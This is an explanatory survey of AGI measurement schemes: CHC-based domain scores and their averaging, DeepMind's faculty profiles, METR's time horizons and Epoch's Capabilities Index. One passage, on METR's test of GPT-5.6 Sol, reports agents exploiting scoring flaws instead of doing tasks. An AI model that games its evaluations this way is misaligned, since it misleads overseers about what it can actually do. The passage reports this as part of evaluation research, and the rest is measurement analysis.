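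In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that the arithmetic mean treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system could earn nine points for speed even if it retained nothing new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which supports using a geometric mean more than the sum they use.

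Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a formula, the power mean, that covers both kinds of average. For *n* domains with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

score = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at −1 the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches negative infinity the result approaches the lowest score. For two domains scored 90 and 10, the result is 50 at *p* = 1, 30 at *p* = 0 and 18 at *p* = −1.

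Because no single value of *p* is obviously right, Fourati averages the results for all values from −1 to 1. The table starts from the draft total of 58% for GPT-5 and shows this average in the last column.

| Model | Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

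GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since its storage score is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, equivalent to a score of 0.0001%, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. If the replacement were a hundred times smaller, the geometric mean would be 10%, and if GPT-5 had really scored 1% for storage, it would be 39%. The result depends almost entirely on the difference between no memory and hardly any, which graders working by hand can't measure.

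The average over *p* is steadier but still very sensitive to the lowest score. If any domain scores a true zero, half the range of *p* contributes nothing, so the average can't exceed 50%. The system with nine scores of 90 gets about a third. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61%, while its average over *p* would more than double, to about 55%.

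The stricter averages also depend on how finely someone divides the list, even when GPT-5's abilities stay the same. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept storage and retrieval together, as McGrew does, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 points, or 20%, in the combined domain. None of the nine domains would then have a score of zero, and with equal weights, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would be 61% and its geometric mean about 54%. Splitting domains into parts lowers the scores instead. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the parts of each domain, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, and its auditory processing score falls from 60% to nearly zero because it scores zero on rhythm and music.

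Fourati also cites as support that GPT-5's 24% is close to its ARC-AGI-2 scores of about 10% or 18%, depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things. The small network later outscored GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that its abilities were better balanced.

Fourati is right that an arithmetic mean can hide a disabling weakness. But the correct value of *p* depends on how much a system can in fact do when one ability is missing. If Goertzel and Wigmore's tricky cognitive synergy is real, *p* should be low. Some models help prove famous theorems despite poor long-term memory, which suggests that *p* should be higher, at least for tasks that need little memory.

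### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the rest. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues include it, so by their measure, running the same model on faster chips could bring it closer to AGI.

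Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A score of 100% in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme means mastery of everything on the list. An educated adult who has forgotten calculus would score lower, but nobody has measured how much lower.

Under the DeepMind plan, testers give each system a wide range of private tasks that vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent party checks the tasks and the results. For each faculty, the testers then report the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms. They include an estimate of the uncertainty because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

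Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beat the median adult on all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real-world settings. This is a much higher standard than matching a typical person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only about one adult in eleven would qualify. Most people's profiles are also jagged, though much less so than GPT-5's.

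The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. To get more tests, Google opened a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues, who announced it, asked entrants to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition and try them on leading models. The prizes totaled $200,000, entries closed on April 16, and Google planned to announce the results on June 1. Besides the tests, profiling a real system requires a representative group of people to take them.

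### Do human abilities divide up a machine?

CHC theory is based largely on factor analysis, which finds the ways in which people differ. An ability that every healthy adult has to about the same degree produces no factor, however important it is, because it doesn't help explain why some people score higher than others. CHC theory could therefore describe human variation well but omit abilities that a mind needs and that a machine might lack.

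The tests may also measure something different in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, people look for the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles are described in words, and then do better than most people. Models also do much worse on an ARC-AGI puzzle when its grid is enlarged, even though its logic stays the same. Puzzles that test reasoning in people with normal sight may therefore mostly test vision in models. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychological tests might lack construct validity for machines, and recommended checking this before using them.

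One weakness can therefore lower several scores. GPT-5 lost six points in visual processing, three in working memory for images, and two in a kind of reasoning where Khoja and Hiscott attribute the loss mainly to poor vision. Together these make up 11 of the 43 points it lost, although visual processing is supposed to be worth only ten.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the ten abilities depend heavily on one another and that many of their tasks test several at once. Their main defence of using human abilities is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients, and offer their list as a starting point that later work should revise. They expect AI to develop abilities that fit none of their ten faculties, and note that some systems already perceive the world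 with lidar, which measures distances with lasers. These replies are reasonable if the aim is to compare AI with people, but they don't establish that a machine needs the abilities on either list to be general.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that using a list psychologists drew up for other purposes has a clear advantage. Because the domains were fixed before anyone saw the results, a developer can't declare success on whichever ones its model happens to be good at. But the paper also notes that covering ten domains doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, which is what ARC-AGI was designed to test.

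### Half the score and half the work

Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI under this definition, which Khoja co-wrote. The figure depends on how the domains are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to give priority to breadth, but call this one of many possible configurations. GPT-5 would score 44% if storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, and 63% if storage counted for nothing. The weights within domains are just as debatable. For example, recognising speech is worth four points and planning only one.

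Even if everyone accepted the weights, some points could take much more work to gain than others. A third of the rise from 27% to 57% came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the version Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not handle images or sound. Adding a missing type of input can raise the score by several points at once, but the remaining points may be much harder to gain.

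Khoja and Hiscott try to estimate how much work remains. They sort advances into ordinary research and engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and shifts as large as the one that produced modern language models. They expect ordinary work to fill every gap except long-term memory storage. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, for example, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% between May 2024 and August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Their evidence is thinner for intuitive physics, where the best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible.

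Some of the gaps had already narrowed, but in different systems. Khoja and Hiscott note that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of factual recall, while Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer. They also note that the startup Sesame AI had much better voice models than the leading laboratories. This is good reason to think the problems are solvable, but the definition requires one system to have all the abilities, and combining them may take further work.

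Storage is the exception. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough because a model's weights stay fixed after release, but that it probably doesn't need a larger shift. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

A simple extrapolation gives almost the same date. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would pass 95% in about September 2028. But both models scored zero on storage, and without those points the total can't exceed 90%. The date therefore depends mostly on progress in storage, which might also raise the other scores, as Cremer and Whittlestone expected when they named flexible memory as a canary.

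## METR's time horizon: how long a task AI can finish

Scores based on human mental abilities depend on how researchers weight the abilities. Another approach is to measure AI by the work it can do. Nilsson's employment test, the destination on the 2012 road map, would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. But the test would count only whole jobs. An AI system that could draft contracts and search case law as well as any lawyer but couldn't appear in court would add nothing to the share.

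METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks, and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it measures length because AI agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together.

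### Timing people and machines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds. One of them is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does it. The last seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Software scores every task.

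METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts at the tasks over a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without a human time, researchers estimated the length.

Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. For tasks graded with a score rather than a pass or fail, METR set the pass mark at roughly the level a person reaches.

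### From success rates to a horizon

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 1/2.

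Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A two-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the agent completes it with probability 1/(1 + *e*^0.6), or 35%. For the 80% horizon, *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, which is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes.

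| Human time | 18 seconds | 12 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99% | 80% | 50% | 35% | 14% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At higher reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

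A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. An agent with that horizon is expected to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the others. METR also excludes long tasks that are easy to split up. For example, it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

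### Seven months, then four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, o3 had reached 110 minutes. Over that period, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1 to see what had changed between the models. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, although the tasks o1 failed were harder.

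In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed, so the measured rate of progress depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

The table shows horizons on the enlarged set. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

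| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

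In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative.

### Running out of long tasks

To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the estimate was "extremely noisy." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

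The set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Because there are so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

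Cheating caused a much bigger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and METR normally marks such attempts as failures. Scored this way, Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest probably underestimates what Sol could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly.

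METR updated the measure again on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new task set are estimates.

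So METR again has tasks long enough to test the newest models, but it knows less about how long those tasks take people. Timing people on them would be expensive. If four people each spent a week on one task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method that predicts human times from how well AI models do on the tasks. But this would overestimate human times for any tasks that are hard only for AI models.

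### From an hour to a month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees tend to become useful after about that long. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had also argued that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for a task would be better than them at writing large programs, founding companies and making scientific discoveries.

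Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there would take about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). At seven months per doubling, that is 52 months, which gives mid-2029. At four months per doubling, it is 30 months, which gives August 2027. Mid-2029 was also Kwa and colleagues' central estimate.

So far, the faster rate has been closer to the actual results. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in December 2026, but Astra, released in September, was already at about that level. A month of work is 2.1 doublings longer than a 40-hour week, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a model with a one-month horizon would appear in the spring of 2027.

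But nobody knows what length of task would signify AGI.

| Length of task | Doublings from one hour | Time at four months each | Time at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 3.0 | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
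| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 16.3 | 5.4 years | 9.5 years |

Choosing a year instead of a month delays the date by about 14 months at the faster rate and by just over two years at the slower one. The delay is fairly small for such a large difference in length because the horizon is growing exponentially. The trend may also change. A year-long project is likely to require more learning on the job than a week-long one, and this has been one of AI's main weaknesses. Progress could slow until developers fix it, and then the horizon might pass a month and a year at almost the same time. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, which no number of doublings would reach.

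They also distinguish a one-month horizon on software tasks from Ngo's one-month AGI, which would have to handle other kinds of work too. Sarma and colleagues use task length more cautiously. They would rethink long forecasts if AI could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, as they would with the automation of AI research. This approach doesn't require deciding which horizon counts as AGI.

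### Whether every doubling is the same size

Extrapolating a horizon assumes that each doubling represents a similar amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this by estimating how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI and comparing that with how long it takes people. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

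Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters for extrapolation because difficulty for AI could again level off, or rise steeply, beyond the tasks METR has timed. If week-long and month-long tasks are almost equally hard for AI, the two doublings from a week to a month could come very quickly.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If those estimates were all off by a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would be off by the same factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. At four months per doubling, the date of a one-month horizon would shift by about five months.

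An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

### Whose hour it is

The professionals METR timed usually started a task knowing nothing about the project. Kwa and colleagues found that hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

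METR accepts that this limits what a horizon means. It says a two-hour task is best thought of as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. If the ratio also held for longer tasks, Astra's week of work would take an experienced maintainer between two and eight hours.

Using a 50% success rate also makes horizons sound more impressive than they are. Few employers would want an assistant that failed at half its tasks, especially if the failures were hard to spot. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, so the choice makes little difference to the trend. METR can't reliably measure a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

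People also failed often, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original set. METR leaves the failures out when it calculates a task's length, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed attempts raised AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR's original tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs have neither. Yet people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes. Automatic scoring also makes tasks easier to train on, because reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up mainly on programming and mathematics tests, and cautions that it may not have sped up in the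 same way on work that is harder to check.

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in their own data. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether the agent has limited resources. Among tasks that took people the same time, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the set. This is reassuring about the trend only up to a point, because software could score even the messier tasks. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

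METR also applied the method to other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a week in software might have one of only a few minutes in some other kind of work. The growth rate also varied, at least between sets of programming tasks. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source software, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. Kwa and colleagues think part of the difference arose because the benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and so are too low for the easiest problems.

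The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar." METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them.

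### Tests on real work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, is closer to Nilsson's idea. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. Human judges can assess work that no program could score, such as a legal brief or a sales presentation. But each task is a single piece of work with its own instructions, so a model could do well on GDPval and still be unable to hold any of the 44 jobs.

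Epoch AI ran a test closer to real employment by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

Other evidence comes from inside AI companies. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to compare the two kinds of work at an 80% success rate. Faisal gives Naam's figures for real work as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were about nine hours for OpenAI's models (33 times as long) and about six hours for Google's (41 times as long).

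METR had not measured those horizons directly. Naam relied on a conversion from the models' scores on other tests, which adds uncertainty. Familiarity with the work could also explain much of the gap. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that familiarity alone could account for a factor of five to 18 if the companies measured tasks by how long their own employees take.

Familiarity doesn't explain the widening of the gap as easily. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Employees knew their own projects in both months, so a constant advantage from familiarity would have left the two growth rates the same. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the difference persists, dates extrapolated from METR's tasks will be too early for most real work.

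## Epoch's capability index: one scale from many tests

METR ran short of tasks that the best models would fail, and other test makers have the same problem. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, was 8% when it was published in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. SWE-bench Verified had other faults as well. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

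When researchers move to a new benchmark, they can't directly compare its scores with those from the old one. A score of 30% on a hard new test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy old one. A single test that covered every possible task would avoid the problem, but such a test exists only in theory.

### A test of everything

Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter defined it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their formula is

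Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. An environment could be a maze, a card game or a stock market, and it includes a rule for handing out rewards. The agent, π, is whatever system is taking the test. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

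Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of three and five bits (real ones would be much longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A collects 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other, while agent B does the reverse. A scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or 0.106, and B scores 0.2/8 + 0.8/32, or 0.05.

None of these symbols refers to people, so the measure needs no human baseline. Its upper limit is the score of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by definition does as well as any agent can. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses this scale to describe AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum. But the scale doesn't show where AGI belongs, so the paper uses the median human to locate it.

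Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method exists for finding the shortest program that simulates an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value but never finish.

The score also depends on the programming language, or more formally on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) is used as the reference. In another language, the first environment might need five bits and the second only three, so A would score 0.05 and B 0.106. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice of language may matter in practice. Theorists often treat it as unimportant, because a fixed-length interpreter can translate one language into another, so program lengths differ by no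 more than a constant. But a 100-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

Others reject the weights altogether. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but doesn't accept Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight. AIXI also isn't directly comparable to the systems people want to measure. It is a method of learning, so *From AGI to ASI* says it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method. A trained model should be compared only with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data.

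### Linking old tests to new ones

Epoch AI's approach is to keep the imperfect tests and work out how they relate to one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, and Epoch AI uses a version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and

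expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

METR uses the same S-shaped curve, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it.

In a hypothetical example, one model has a capability of 130 and another has a capability of 150. An easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and a hard one has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2.

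| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 130 | 50% | 2% |
| Model at 150 | 88% | 50% |

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. For the weaker model on the hard benchmark, *α*(*C* − *D*) is 0.2 × (130 − 150), or −4, so the formula gives a score of 1/(1 + *e*⁴), or about 2%.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

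Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out release dates and the amount of computing used in training, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The index can place models on one scale despite gaps in the data, as long as enough models have taken both old and new tests. Suppose model A scored 27% on an old benchmark and a later model, B, scored 73%. If the benchmark's slope is 0.1, A's capability is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty and B's is 10 points above it, so B is 20 points above A. B also took a new benchmark with the same slope and scored 27%, while a more recent model, C, scored 73%. C is therefore 20 points above B and 40 above A, although A and C never took the same test.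 Without B's scores on both benchmarks, there would be no way to place the new benchmark relative to the old one.

Saturated benchmarks can still help place old models, but they are of little use for new ones. With a slope of 0.1, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2% and one 50 points above it 99.3%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference. Near the middle of the curve, the same ten points raise the score from 50% to 73%. Tests that are too hard have a similar problem, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models had done well on them. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

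The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score the same, because the differences between them don't change. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions the same. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and on their scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Sonnet.

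### The pace since 2023

Epoch AI published these scores in September 2026. All seven models held the record when they came out.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151–155 |
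| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |

The highest score rose by about 6 points a year among models that answer without first reasoning at length, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

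Leads have also become shorter. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for about a year, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. By the summer of 2026 the best models were so close that their order was uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, both well within Fable 5's interval. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*. That month Epoch AI changed its statistical method, partly to estimate uncertainty better.

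The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good, though the date and cause are less clear. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the record scores and found that progress was 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just under the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time. The bend came five months before the first reasoning model.

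In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter test, comparing how well different curves predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On a fourth index, based on WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. In WeirdML, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

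The index can also help distinguish progress due to better methods from progress due to more computing. Ho and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in the amount of computing used to train them, and estimated how much capability extra computing adds. They concluded that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Better methods alone would then account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units by which the top score rose each year on their original scale. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models. The plausible yearly reduction ranges from none to fiftyfold.

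### How much one number explains

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Whether two benchmarks covered the same subject changed the correlation by only about 0.1.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for the common factor directly. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, captured about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. The second was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

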